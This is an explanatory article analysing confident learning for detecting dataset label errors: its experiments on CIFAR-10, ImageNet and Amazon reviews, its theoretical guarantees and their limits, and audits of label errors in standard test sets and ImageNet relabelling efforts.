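Removing the flagged labels made the final classifier much more accurate. With 40% noise and a sparsity of 0.6, a network trained on the noisy labels got 57.3% of the unaltered test images right. Cleaning the data with the off-diagonal rule raised accuracy to 86.9%. INCV, which repeats cross-validation over several rounds, reached 73.6%, and none of the other six published methods in the comparison got above 62%. Some of those methods did much better when the errors were spread evenly. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, scored 76.1% at zero sparsity and 59.8% at 0.6, while confident learning scored about 87% at both.

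Most of this gain came from removing labels that differed from the model's top prediction. That rule alone reached 84.2% in the same setting, which accounts for about 27 of the 30 points, and the class thresholds added less than three.

The training procedure may have helped a little too. For a fair comparison with some of the other methods, Northcutt and colleagues also trained with Co-Teaching, in which two networks select examples for each other. They set it up using the true noise level, which someone with a new dataset wouldn't know. But Co-Teaching reached only 58.1% on the uncleaned labels, so it's unlikely to explain much of the improvement.

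Results were much worse at 70% noise. Accuracy was between 31% and 42% with the confident learning rules and between 27% and 30% with plain training, while guessing would give 10%. The typical error in the estimated joint distribution rose to between 0.010 and 0.017. When only 30% of the labels are right, a class's most common label can easily be a wrong one, and a model trained on those labels will learn the wrong label for that class.

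When experimenters switch labels artificially, they know every true label, so they can measure recall, which isn't possible when people check only the flagged examples. Artificial switching also guarantees that the noise is class-conditional, so a clear picture of a frog is as likely to get a wrong label as a blurred one. These experiments therefore test whether the method works with a real network's imperfect probabilities when its assumption about the noise is true. They can't test how often that assumption is true, or how much accuracy the method loses when the same pictures are hard for both people and the model to classify.

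Kuan and Mueller found evidence that people and models struggle with the same pictures. One of their rankings ignored the given labels and put the pictures with the most evenly spread predicted probabilities first. On one set of human labels for CIFAR-10, errors were 5.8 times as common among the 100 most uncertain pictures as in the whole dataset. On a noisier set of human labels, they were 1.8 times as common. With artificial errors, they were only 0.1 times as common, so the model's uncertainty didn't help find them. Part of the difference could come from entire classes that are hard for everyone, which the assumption of class-conditional noise allows. Even so, Kuan and Mueller concluded that tests on artificial errors can't replace tests on real ones.

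### Flagged photographs in ImageNet

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet's training set with its original labels. They pruned by noise rate and had people check a random sample of 500 flagged photographs. Of these, 58% had a real issue: a wrong label, several objects in one picture, or overlapping classes. The other 42% were false alarms. The proportion with plain labelling errors must have been lower than 58%, but the paper doesn't report it. It also gives no figure for recall, because people checked only flagged photographs.

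They then retrained networks after removing 20%, 40% and so on up to all of the flagged photographs. Validation accuracy was nearly always higher than after removing the same number at random, which shows that the flagged photographs were less useful for training than average. Removing as much as a tenth of the dataset still gave a moderate improvement over training on everything. The improvement was far smaller than on CIFAR-10, as expected for a dataset with fewer errors. The validation labels had not been cleaned either, which may have hidden some of the gain.

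The confident joint was perhaps more useful for finding problems with the classes themselves. Its largest cells for mistakes were:

| Given label | Guessed true label | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| projectile | missile | 645 |
| tub | bathtub | 539 |
| breastplate | cuirass | 476 |
| green lizard | chameleon | 437 |
| chameleon | green lizard | 435 |
| missile | projectile | 433 |
| maillot | maillot | 417 |

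ImageNet has at most 1,300 training photographs per class, so 645 is about half of the projectile class. It's hard to believe that people mislabeled so many by accident. The method also counts many photographs labeled "missile" as projectiles. A missile is a kind of projectile, so both labels can be right for the same photograph. The "maillot" row is even stranger, because ImageNet has two separate classes with that name, both for the same type of swimsuit.

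A duplicated class produces large counts even if nobody has made a mistake. The model can't tell the two classes apart, so it gives each a probability of around one half. Both thresholds are then also around one half, and small random differences determine which one a photograph passes, so many photographs are counted under the other class. These counts measure how much the two classes overlap, so merging the classes would reduce them but relabelling would not. *cleanlab 2.0* (Northcutt, Mueller and Athalye, 2022) introduced a function that lists pairs of classes to consider merging.

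The thresholds aren't essential for this purpose either. The plain confusion matrix ranked these pairs in a similar order.

### Star ratings in Amazon Reviews

The last large training experiment used about ten million Amazon reviews and a simple text classifier. Northcutt and colleagues treated the star rating as the label and left out two-star and four-star reviews, which are easily confused with one-star and five-star ones and could have made the method look better than it was. Many of the flagged ratings looked like slips, such as one star for a review that praised the product throughout. But the method made mistakes on sarcasm because the classifier ignores word order. For example, it predicted five stars for a one-star review that sarcastically welcomed more generic R&B.

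The researchers estimated that fewer than 4% of the ratings were wrong, too few for cleaning to affect accuracy much. To include more errors without inventing any, they started their million-review training set with reviews that the five rules had already flagged, then filled the remainder with a random selection of the other reviews.

Cleaning this set with the off-diagonal rule raised accuracy on separate test reviews from 84.4% to 90.1% with the longest training. The plain top-prediction rule did almost as well, at 90.0%. The researchers hadn't added flagged reviews to the test set, so the gain shows that the removed reviews were making the classifier worse. But the design strongly favours the method, because the same method, with the same type of classifier, had picked out the flagged reviews in the first place. Finding them again doesn't show that their ratings are wrong, since sarcastic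 reviews with correct ratings would also make this classifier worse. Flagged reviews also made up nearly a quarter of the new set, compared with about 3% of the original training reviews.

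## Under what conditions is the estimate provably correct?

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds every label error and flags no correct labels, provided that the noise is class-conditional and the auditing model's probabilities meet certain conditions. They first assume these probabilities are perfect, then allow errors in them.

### Perfect probabilities

The probabilities are "ideal" if every example of a true class gets the same ones and these equal the class's noise rates. For every example whose true label is j,

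predicted probability of label i = p(ỹ = i | y* = j).

The leopards and jaguars in the earlier example had ideal probabilities. Every leopard had 0.90 for "leopard" and 0.10 for "jaguar", and every jaguar had 0.05 for "leopard" and 0.95 for "jaguar".

The class thresholds then follow a simple formula. The threshold t_i is an average over the examples with given label i. Among these, a share p(y* = j | ỹ = i) belongs to true class j, and each of them has the predicted probability p(ỹ = i | y* = j). So

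t_i = sum over all classes j of p(ỹ = i | y* = j) × p(y* = j | ỹ = i).

This is Lemma 1 in the paper. It gives the jaguar threshold of 0.83 found earlier. The leopard threshold is 0.90 × 540/560 + 0.05 × 20/560 = 0.87.

### Why the counts come out right

Theorem 1 says that with ideal probabilities the confident joint is exactly right if each diagonal entry of the noise transition matrix is the largest in its row and in its column. With a row for each given label and a column for each true label, the two conditions mean:

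- Row: the label "dog" is more likely for a dog than for any other animal.
- Column: a dog is more likely to get the label "dog" than any other label.

The noise can still be heavy. In this invented matrix for equal numbers of dogs, foxes and cows, 43% of the labels are wrong, but both conditions hold:

| Given label | True dog | True fox | True cow | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **dog** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
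| **fox** | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| **cow** | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The proof first shows that every example passes the threshold for its true class. By Lemma 1, each threshold is a weighted average of the entries in its row. The diagonal entry is the largest in the row, so it can't be below that average. For instance, every dog has a dog probability of 0.50, which is above the threshold of 0.43.

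An example can also pass the threshold for a wrong class. Every fox has a dog probability of 0.45, above the dog threshold of 0.43, so every fox causes a collision. The method then picks the more probable class, which is fox at 0.50. The column condition guarantees this because it makes the true class the most probable one for every example. The method therefore counts each example once, under its given label and true class. The collision rules in the paper's formula and its code give the same result here, because the true class is the most probable overall and also passes its threshold.

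With two classes, ideal probabilities never cause a collision, so only the row condition matters. It holds exactly when the two error rates add up to less than one, which Zhu and colleagues also assume. One of the rates can be above one half. Suppose 60% of leopards were labeled "jaguar" and 10% of jaguars were labeled "leopard". Every leopard would have a jaguar probability of 0.60 and every jaguar 0.90, and the jaguar threshold would fall between the two. Confident learning would still separate the animals, but taking the model's top prediction would classify them all as jaguars.

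When both conditions hold, however, the top prediction is also always right. Northcutt and colleagues therefore call Theorem 1 a sanity check, and their main argument for the thresholds is about models with imperfect probabilities.

Under the theorem's conditions, confident learning finds exactly the label errors in the dataset, but the share of errors in a small dataset can differ from the underlying noise rate. The paper illustrates this with a class of five examples and a noise rate of 0.39, for which the closest possible estimate is 2/5. The paper treats the difference as rounding, but chance is a bigger problem than rounding because five such examples contain exactly two errors only about a third of the time.

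### Errors shared by a whole class

The first relaxation, Corollary 1.1, lets the model be wrong about a class in the same way for every example:

predicted probability of j = a_j × (ideal probability of j) + b_j.

The threshold becomes a_j × t_j + b_j, so a_j and b_j cancel out and the same examples pass. The overconfident model in the earlier example of five A labels and five B labels fits this pattern, with a_j about 0.58 and b_j about 0.48 for class A.

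The paper allows a_j to be any real number, but the cancellation only works if a_j is positive. If it is negative, the inequality reverses, and if it is zero, every example has the same predicted probability for class j and meets the threshold. Only a very bad classifier would produce either case, so this oversight in the statement is unlikely to matter in practice.

The corollary also assumes that there are no collisions, which is a more important restriction. Suppose a model trained on the dogs, foxes and cows above overestimates every dog probability by 0.04 and underestimates every fox probability by 0.04. The thresholds move to 0.47 for dog and 0.35 for fox. Each fox now has probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.46 for fox, so it still passes both thresholds, but the method counts it as a dog because dog is the more probable class. Excluding collisions also lets Northcutt and colleagues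 drop the column condition, which the proof of Theorem 1 needs only to resolve collisions.

### Errors that differ between examples

Ideal probabilities for ten classes take at most 100 different values, and errors shared by a whole class don't add any. A real network could produce 500,000 different values for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Theorem 2 therefore lets each example have its own error for each class, within a limit:

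distance between the error and the average error for class j < distance between the ideal probability of j and t_j.

The average error shifts the threshold and the probabilities by the same amount, so it cancels out. The rest of each error is too small to move a probability across the threshold. The theorem still requires the row condition and no collisions. It also requires the errors to be spread symmetrically around the class average, and the dataset to be large enough for them to average out.

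Suppose a dataset has 400 dogs and 300 foxes, with 40 of the dogs labelled "fox" and 60 of the foxes labelled "dog". Lemma 1 gives thresholds of 0.80 for dog and 0.70 for fox. A dog labelled "fox" has ideal probabilities of 0.90 for dog and 0.10 for fox. If the errors on other pictures average out to zero, this is what happens as the model becomes less sure about that dog:

| p(dog) | p(fox) | Size of error | Result |
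|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | Counted as a dog, so the method finds the wrong label |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Still counted as a dog |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Passes no threshold, so it isn't counted |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Counted as a fox, so the wrong label looks correct |

The count is right for errors of up to 0.10. The fox probability is nearly 0.60 below its threshold, but the two probabilities must add up to one, so the smaller margin limits the error in both.

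That margin depends on how many labels are wrong. By Lemma 1, the distance between the threshold for "dog" and a dog's ideal probability is the share of examples labeled "dog" that are really foxes, multiplied by the difference between a dog's and a fox's chance of getting the label "dog". Here it is 60/420 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10. With any number of classes, the margin for a class's own members can't be larger than the share of wrong labels among the examples given that class. The theorem therefore requires more accurate models for cleaner datasets. If 3% of the "dog" labels are wrong, a dog's predicted probability can be at most 0.03 too low, apart from any error shared by the whole class.

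If no other animal gets the label "dog", the margin is zero. The threshold then equals a dog's ideal probability, and any dog with a slightly lower probability falls below it. Northcutt and colleagues state that the limits never collapse to a single value, which is wrong in this case. This does fairly little harm for correctly labelled dogs, because the method leaves them uncounted and doesn't flag them. But the method would also miss a dog labelled "fox" if its dog probability were slightly too low.

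### How much do the theorems establish?

Theorem 2 comes close to assuming its conclusion. Theorem 1 already shows that ideal probabilities lead to the right counts, and the limit on errors then keeps every probability on the same side of its class threshold. Theorem 2 usefully adds that an average error shared by a class cancels out. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on noisy labels will keep its errors within the limit. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with 20% noise, where the noise was class-conditional by construction, a third of the labels flagged by the off-diagonal rule were correct, whereas none would have been if the theorem's conditions had held.

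The ideal condition also constrains the data, because predicted probabilities can be ideal only if every input makes its true class certain. Many real datasets contain pictures or reviews that don't. Suppose 10% of leopards and 95% of jaguars are labeled "jaguar", and a blurred photograph has a 60% chance of showing a leopard and a 40% chance of showing a jaguar. A model that had learned the noise perfectly would give the label "jaguar" a probability of 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.44. This matches neither the ideal value for a leopard (0.10) nor the one for a jaguar (0.95), and the photograph would pass neither class's threshold.

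An appendix to *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* sets out two ways for a count to go wrong. For an example of true class j, they are:

- The true class falls below its threshold: error in p(j) < t_j − ideal probability of j.
- A false class k reaches its threshold: error in p(k) ≥ t_k − ideal probability of k.

For the dog labelled "fox", the dog probability falls below its threshold when it is more than 0.10 too low, and the fox probability reaches its threshold when it is at least 0.60 too high. If the true class's probability is below its threshold, a wrong label can be missed, and if a false class's probability reaches its threshold, a correct label can be counted as an error. In the second case, the count is still right if the true class also reaches its threshold and has the higher probability, although the appendix presents a false class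 reaching its threshold as always causing a miscount.

The same paper shows photographs that confident learning flagged as label errors, although human reviewers found the labels correct. One is the view out the front window of a plane's cockpit, and another is a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. A model that has mostly seen whole planes from outside could well assign too low a probability to "airplane" and too high a probability to some other class.

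### Can noisy labels reveal the noise rates at all?

Even a perfect model and unlimited data don't generally reveal the noise rates. Under class-conditional noise,

p(ỹ = i | x) = sum over all classes j of p(ỹ = i | y* = j) × p(y* = j | x).

A perfect model provides the left side. On the right, both the noise rates and the true-class probabilities are unknown, and different combinations of them can give the same result. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that it is impossible to estimate both without a further assumption.

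In the leopard and jaguar example, the model gives 600 photographs a 10% chance of the label "jaguar" and 400 a 95% chance. One explanation is that the first group are all leopards, the second are all jaguars, and 80 labels are wrong. Another is that every label is correct, perhaps because it came from a DNA test, and some animals of each species look like the other in photographs. The photographs, labels and predictions would be identical in both cases, so confident learning would report 80 errors either way. In the second case, all 80 reported errors would be correct labels. The ideal condition rules out the second explanation by assuming that photographs always reveal the animal.

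Estimating the noise rates requires a much weaker assumption than finding each wrong label. An anchor point is an example whose true class is certain from the input. Under the ideal condition, every example is an anchor point, but *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini et al., 2016) proved that one per class is enough to estimate the noise rates if the model's predicted noisy-label probabilities are exact. At an anchor point for leopards, p(y* = leopard | x) is 1 and the other terms in the sum are zero, so the predicted probabilities are the leopard column of the noise transition matrix.

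For each class, the method picks the example with the highest predicted probability of that label and records all its probabilities, so nobody needs to know the anchor points in advance. Here it would pick a photograph with probabilities of 0.90 for "leopard" and 0.10 for "jaguar". The known label shares then determine the rest of the joint distribution. If L is the true share of leopards, 0.56 = 0.90 × L + 0.05 × (1 − L), so L is 0.60.

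Patrini and colleagues thought that a large dataset might well contain anchor points, but found it harder to justify assuming that a network models the noisy labels perfectly. In most of their experiments, they used the example at the 97th percentile of predicted probability instead of the highest. This worked badly on CIFAR-100, possibly because it has few images per class, so they used the maximum there. Their estimates were often close to the true matrix, and small errors in them did little harm to the final classifier.

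For two classes, an even weaker condition called irreducibility is enough. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, explain that under this condition the leopard photographs cannot be described as a mixture of typical jaguar photographs and something else, or vice versa. They say they found no easy way to extend this result to more classes.

Other methods don't search for anchor points explicitly. *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* (Lin, Pi and colleagues, 2023) describes the methods with and without anchor points in one geometric framework. Each example's noisy-label probabilities are a weighted average of the matrix's columns, so they lie inside a shape whose corners are those columns. The methods look for the smallest shape that contains all the examples.

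With two classes, the shape is an interval. The jaguar probabilities above run from 0.10 to 0.95, so the smallest interval that contains them gives noise rates of 10% and 5%. The largest possible interval, from 0 to 1, corresponds to no label errors. Choosing the smallest interval overestimates the noise when anchor points are missing. If every photograph were slightly ambiguous and the probabilities ran only from 0.15 to 0.90, the estimates would be 15% and 10%, even if the true rates were 10% and 5%.

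### Guarantees for a finite dataset

Most of these results assume exact probabilities or unlimited data. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) give what they believe are the first guarantees for estimating the matrix from a finite dataset. They assume class-conditional noise and the same row condition as Northcutt and colleagues.

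Their method learns a rule for each class that selects examples very likely to have that label, while selecting a minimum share of the data. It then counts the given labels among the selected examples. If 95% of the examples selected for "jaguar" have that label and 5% have the label "leopard", those are the estimated noise rates for jaguars. This is close to how rank pruning estimated its noise rates. But the guarantee doesn't transfer directly to confident learning, because their method uses separate data for learning the rule and for counting, and it doesn't rescale the counts.

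If the rule is the best possible one, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in each noise rate for class j is at most

2r / (d − e) + √(2 ln(m/δ) / s),

where r is the smallest achievable share of other classes among the selected examples, d is the diagonal entry for class j, e is the next largest entry in its row, m is the number of classes and s is the number of selected examples. A less than perfect rule adds a further term. More data shrinks the square root but not r. If there are no anchor points, r stays above zero however few examples the rule selects, and some bias may remain.

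For jaguars, d is 0.95 and e is 0.10. If 2% of the selected photographs show leopards, the first term is 0.047. With 1,000 selected photographs and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.086. The total of 0.13 is a worst-case limit, and the real error would probably be much smaller. Still, a limit of 0.13 isn't very useful when the noise rate is 0.05. With 100,000 selected photographs, the second term falls below 0.01.

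De Juan and colleagues criticise anchor-point methods for relying on the predicted probabilities at a single point, which are hard to estimate when the inputs have many features. Under a standard smoothness assumption, halving the error with ten features can take about 4,000 times as much data. Their method averages over selected examples instead, which requires much less data. In tests on MNIST and a dataset of letters, its errors kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method stopped improving. Confident learning also counts over many examples, so it should largely avoid this problem, but nobody has proved a comparable finite-sample bound for it.

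### More labels or a few checked ones

Collecting several labels for each example can remove the need for anchor points. Liu and colleagues consider an example with a 70% chance of receiving a positive label. It could be positive with certainty, with error rates of 30% for both classes. It could also have a 70% chance of being positive, with error rates of 10% for positives and 23.3% for negatives. One label per example can't distinguish these cases.

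Three independent labels with the same error rates are provably enough to identify the noise rates for an example whose true class is uncertain, and fewer are not. With two classes, the three unknowns are the chance that the example is positive and the two error rates. The probabilities of getting zero, one, two or three positive labels give three independent equations, while two labels give only two. The equations don't determine which class is which, but assuming that most labels are right resolves this. The result also covers noise that depends on the input, where errors can be indistinguishable from correct labels if there is only a single set of labels.

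Confident learning has only one label per example, so it can't use this approach. Zhu and colleagues instead have experts check a small sample. Under class-conditional noise, the share of expert-confirmed positives that were labeled negative estimates one error rate, and the confirmed negatives give the other in the same way. This method doesn't need anchor points or accurate predicted probabilities. For the leopards and jaguars, reliable checks on a few of the 80 suspect photographs would be enough to tell whether the labels were wrong or the animals just looked alike.

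## What did it find in ten standard test sets?

A wrong label in a test set can make a correct prediction count as a mistake. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to search for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, then paid people to check the labels it flagged. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. They chose highly cited datasets of different kinds from Wikipedia's list of machine learning datasets.

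### From flags to confirmed errors

The researchers usually trained a model on a dataset's training set, then continued training it on the test set with cross-validation. For ImageNet, they used an existing ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier. Caltech-256, QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews have no separate test set, so the researchers searched those datasets in full. For each dataset, they tried several common models and kept the most accurate one.

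The estimated joint distribution gave the number of errors in each dataset, and confident learning flagged that many examples with the lowest normalized margins. It flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use for testing because the test set's labels aren't public.

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then independently judged each flagged example. They saw it next to typical examples of the given label and of the model's top prediction, and could choose either label, both or neither. They took about five seconds per image, and all the checking cost $1,623. QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flagged examples to check them all, so the workers judged random samples.

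A flagged label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it as the only correct label.

| Dataset | Examples | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
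| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles from an online game) | 50,426,266 | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews (product reviews) | 9,996,437 | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
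| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The 3.3% is the unweighted average of the last column, so MNIST counts as much as QuickDraw, which is 5,000 times larger. Without QuickDraw, the average falls to 2.6%. The researchers call 3.3% a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged examples, and the rest could contain more errors.

The study also reports that workers confirmed 51% of the flags, again an average across the datasets. The rates range from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet. In the first four datasets in the table, about three-quarters or more of the flags were false alarms. A high rate of false alarms is hard to avoid in a clean dataset, because even a digit classifier with 99% accuracy gets 100 of MNIST's 10,000 digits wrong, far more than the 15 labels the workers rejected.

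### What counted as an error

Confirmed errors include examples whose given label is correct. The researchers sorted them into four groups according to the workers' majority answer:

| Dataset | Confirmed | Predicted label is right | Both labels are right | Neither is right | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,916 | 1,428 | 597 | 293 | 598 |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 318 | 20 | 37 | 210 |
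| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 18 | 0 | 4 | 32 |
| QuickDraw (sample) | 1,870 | 1,047 | 20 | 240 | 563 |
| IMDB | 725 | 173 | – | – | 552 |
| Amazon Reviews (sample) | 732 | 302 | – | – | 430 |

The researchers call the first group correctable, because the workers agreed on a replacement label. It contains just under half of ImageNet's confirmed errors. In another 597 photographs, the workers saw both objects, so the given label was incomplete but not wrong. The 598 photographs without a majority could be mislabeled or just difficult.

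The error counts for the text datasets depend even more on how the study defined an error. For 552 of the 725 IMDB errors, the workers couldn't agree whether the review was positive or negative. Each IMDB label comes from the score the reviewer gave the film, so a review that mixes praise and complaint may be a poor example of a positive review, but its label can still match what the reviewer thought.

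A stricter count would include only examples where a majority of workers chose the predicted label or neither label. For the nine datasets with a breakdown, this lowers the average error rate from 3.5% to 2.0%. The stricter count may exclude some real errors on which the workers were split.

### Checking the photographs that were not flagged

To find out what the method had missed, the researchers also reviewed unflagged ImageNet photographs. They randomly picked one flagged and one unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 classes. Sixty-six classes had no flagged photograph, which left 1,934 to review. Three of the researchers and an experienced data labeller acted as expert reviewers. They didn't know which photographs the method had flagged, and they looked up unfamiliar animals and objects. At least two of them judged each photograph, and they discussed the 23% they disagreed on until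 they reached a consensus. This took 67 seconds per photograph on average.

| Experts' verdict | Flagged (934) | Not flagged (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Given label is right | 548 (59%) | 840 (84%) |
| Predicted label is right | 165 (18%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Both labels are right | 122 (13%) | 91 (9.1%) |
| Neither is right | 99 (11%) | 37 (3.7%) |

The experts found an issue with 41% of the flagged photographs and 16% of the unflagged ones. Flagged photographs were 2.6 times as likely to have an issue, so checking them first makes sense if there isn't time to check everything. But unflagged photographs make up 89% of the dataset, so the ones with an issue account for about 14% of all the photographs. Adding the 6% that the workers had already confirmed gives the study's revised estimate that about 20% of the photographs have an issue.

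On these figures, the flagged photographs contained less than a third of the problems. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents, also found that confident learning's estimates were too low by a factor of two to six.

Only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs had a clear replacement label, partly because the most common issue was a second object in the picture. The review also limited this number by offering the experts only one replacement, the model's most probable class other than the given label. When the model predicts a wrong given label, its next most probable class may be wrong too. The experts would then have to answer "neither", so the 3.2% leaves out any error where the right label was further down the model's list.

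The Mechanical Turk workers chose the predicted label for 205 of the 934 flagged photographs the experts reviewed, and the experts chose it for 165, so the experts disagreed with at least 40 of the workers' corrections, about a fifth. Another photograph in the study had the given label "tick" and the predicted label "scorpion". The workers chose "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither.

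### How corrected labels changed the rankings

The researchers next tested 34 ready-made ImageNet classifiers from the software libraries PyTorch and Keras. When they removed the 1,488 photographs for which the workers hadn't agreed on a single label and corrected the 1,428 correctable labels, the ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

They then scored the models on the correctable photographs alone, and the order changed drastically. These are the results for five of the models:

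| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Rank | Accuracy, corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |

NASNet, a large, accurate model, had a corrected accuracy 16 points lower than that of ResNet-18, a small one. Thirteen of those points came from photographs where NASNet predicted the original label, which the workers had rejected. It did this three times as often as ResNet-18.

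The researchers suggest two explanations. Larger models may learn more of the patterns in ImageNet's labelling mistakes, which occur in both training and test photographs. Designers may also have kept model changes that raised test accuracy, including some that helped only on wrong labels. The study doesn't separate these causes. Small size alone doesn't make a model do well on the corrected labels, since AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a very compact model, came last on them.

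These differences hardly affect the full ranking. The correctable photographs are only 2.9% of the remaining test set, so a 16-point difference on them changes overall accuracy by about half a point.

According to the study's abstract, ResNet-18 outperforms ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled examples "increases by just 6%". This means six percentage points, from 2.9% to about 9% of the test set, which triples their share. The researchers simulated noisier test sets by removing other photographs at random, and reaching 9% requires discarding more than two-thirds of them.

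The 9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the models' accuracies. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the correctable photographs. If those are 9% of the test set, ResNet-18 is more accurate overall only if ResNet-50 leads by less than 0.9 points on the other 91%. PyTorch reports accuracies of about 70% for ResNet-18 and 76% for ResNet-50 on the ordinary validation set. With a gap of about six points, the study's formula implies that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 only when correctable photographs made up around 40% of the test set. Few datasets have that many wrong labels, so the advice to prefer smaller models for noisy data rests on weak evidence.

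The researchers found the same pattern in 13 classifiers for CIFAR-10, but the correctable set contains only 18 images. VGG-11 got 12 of them right and the larger VGG-19 got seven. The ImageNet result is more robust. It held when the researchers required four workers (960 photographs) or all five (468 photographs) to agree on the replacement label, but it disappeared when they counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's top five.

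### Did the choice of photographs favour some models?

The correctable photographs are those for which the auditing model predicted a label other than the given one and the workers accepted that prediction, so they are not a random sample of ImageNet's label errors. The auditing model would therefore score 100% on the corrected labels and zero on the original ones, however well it did on other mislabelled photographs.

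Suppose that 100 photographs have wrong labels. Model A recognises photographs 1 to 80 and model B recognises 21 to 100, so they are equally good. If the test includes only the photographs that A recognises, it leaves out 81 to 100, which B recognises and A doesn't. A then gets 80 out of 80, and B gets 60 out of 80, or 75%. A third model that made nearly the same mistakes as A would also score close to 100%.

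The correctable set leaves out any photograph where a ResNet-50 made the same mistake as the original label, so NASNet may have received no credit for some photographs it classified correctly. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have closely related designs, so their mistakes may well be similar.

The study's results give this some support. Seven model designs appear in both libraries, with the same structure but separately prepared weights. The PyTorch version did better on the corrected labels for six of them. The PyTorch version of ResNet-50 came 2nd, with 73.7% accuracy, and the Keras version came 28th, with 66.8%. Model size can't explain that seven-point gap, which is nearly half the gap between ResNet-18 and NASNet. The PyTorch models may have been more like the auditing model in their training or in how they processed the photographs. But neither ResNet-50 scored 100%, so neither can have been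 exactly the auditing model, and it's hard to say which was closer to it.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this explanation on the correctable ImageNet photographs, so it rests only on how the set was made. The nearest evidence comes from language tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used one language model at a time to remove the easy examples from four test sets, then compared 18 models on what was left. The ranking changed depending on which model did the filtering, and models built from the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly.

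Phang and colleagues' filter kept examples that were hard for the filtering model, which put similar models at a disadvantage. The correctable set instead keeps examples that the auditing model got right, which should favor similar models. That advantage could be quite different in size for photographs. Phang and colleagues also found that their filter kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on debatable labels.

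### Later relabelling of ImageNet

Using several auditing models can reduce the influence of any one of them. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), researchers assembled 19 models with different designs and training data, then used a selection of them to suggest labels for the whole validation set. People chose from these suggestions and the original label. Other groups relabelled parts of the validation set using their own methods.

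Published corrections to ImageNet's validation labels often disagreed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) compared them and found that more than one study had reviewed 57% of the photographs. The studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the whole set, or a little over half of the photographs they had in common.

Much of the disagreement came from classes that overlap or are loosely defined. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", and two classes that both contain sunglasses. The "tiger cat" class includes striped house cats, South American wild cats and tigers. All 50 validation photographs labelled "canoe" show kayaks, which are errors only if the definition of a canoe excludes kayaks.

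In August 2026, the same group published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation photographs. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe how seven trained annotators studied each class, rewrote unclear definitions and labelled every object that stood out. They found the original label wrong for about 12% of the photographs:

- 2,763 show one ImageNet class, but not the one in the label.
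- 1,387 show several ImageNet classes, none of them the one in the label.
- 1,886 show no ImageNet class at all.

A third of the photographs show more than one class, and the original label is usually one of them. The earlier estimate of 20% included many of these photographs as errors. The 2021 experts' verdicts, applied to the whole validation set, imply that about 9% of the labels were wrong and another 9% or 10% were right but incomplete. ReImageNet's figure for wrong labels is fairly close, at 12%. It has many more incomplete labels, perhaps because that number depends on how many background objects people decide to label.

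Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) report a lower figure, 8.09%, in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, where they used ReImageNet to test a method of auditing labels. The figure covers only the 30,908 photographs with exactly one valid original label and one valid corrected label. It excludes photographs with several classes or none, so it isn't an error rate for the whole validation set.

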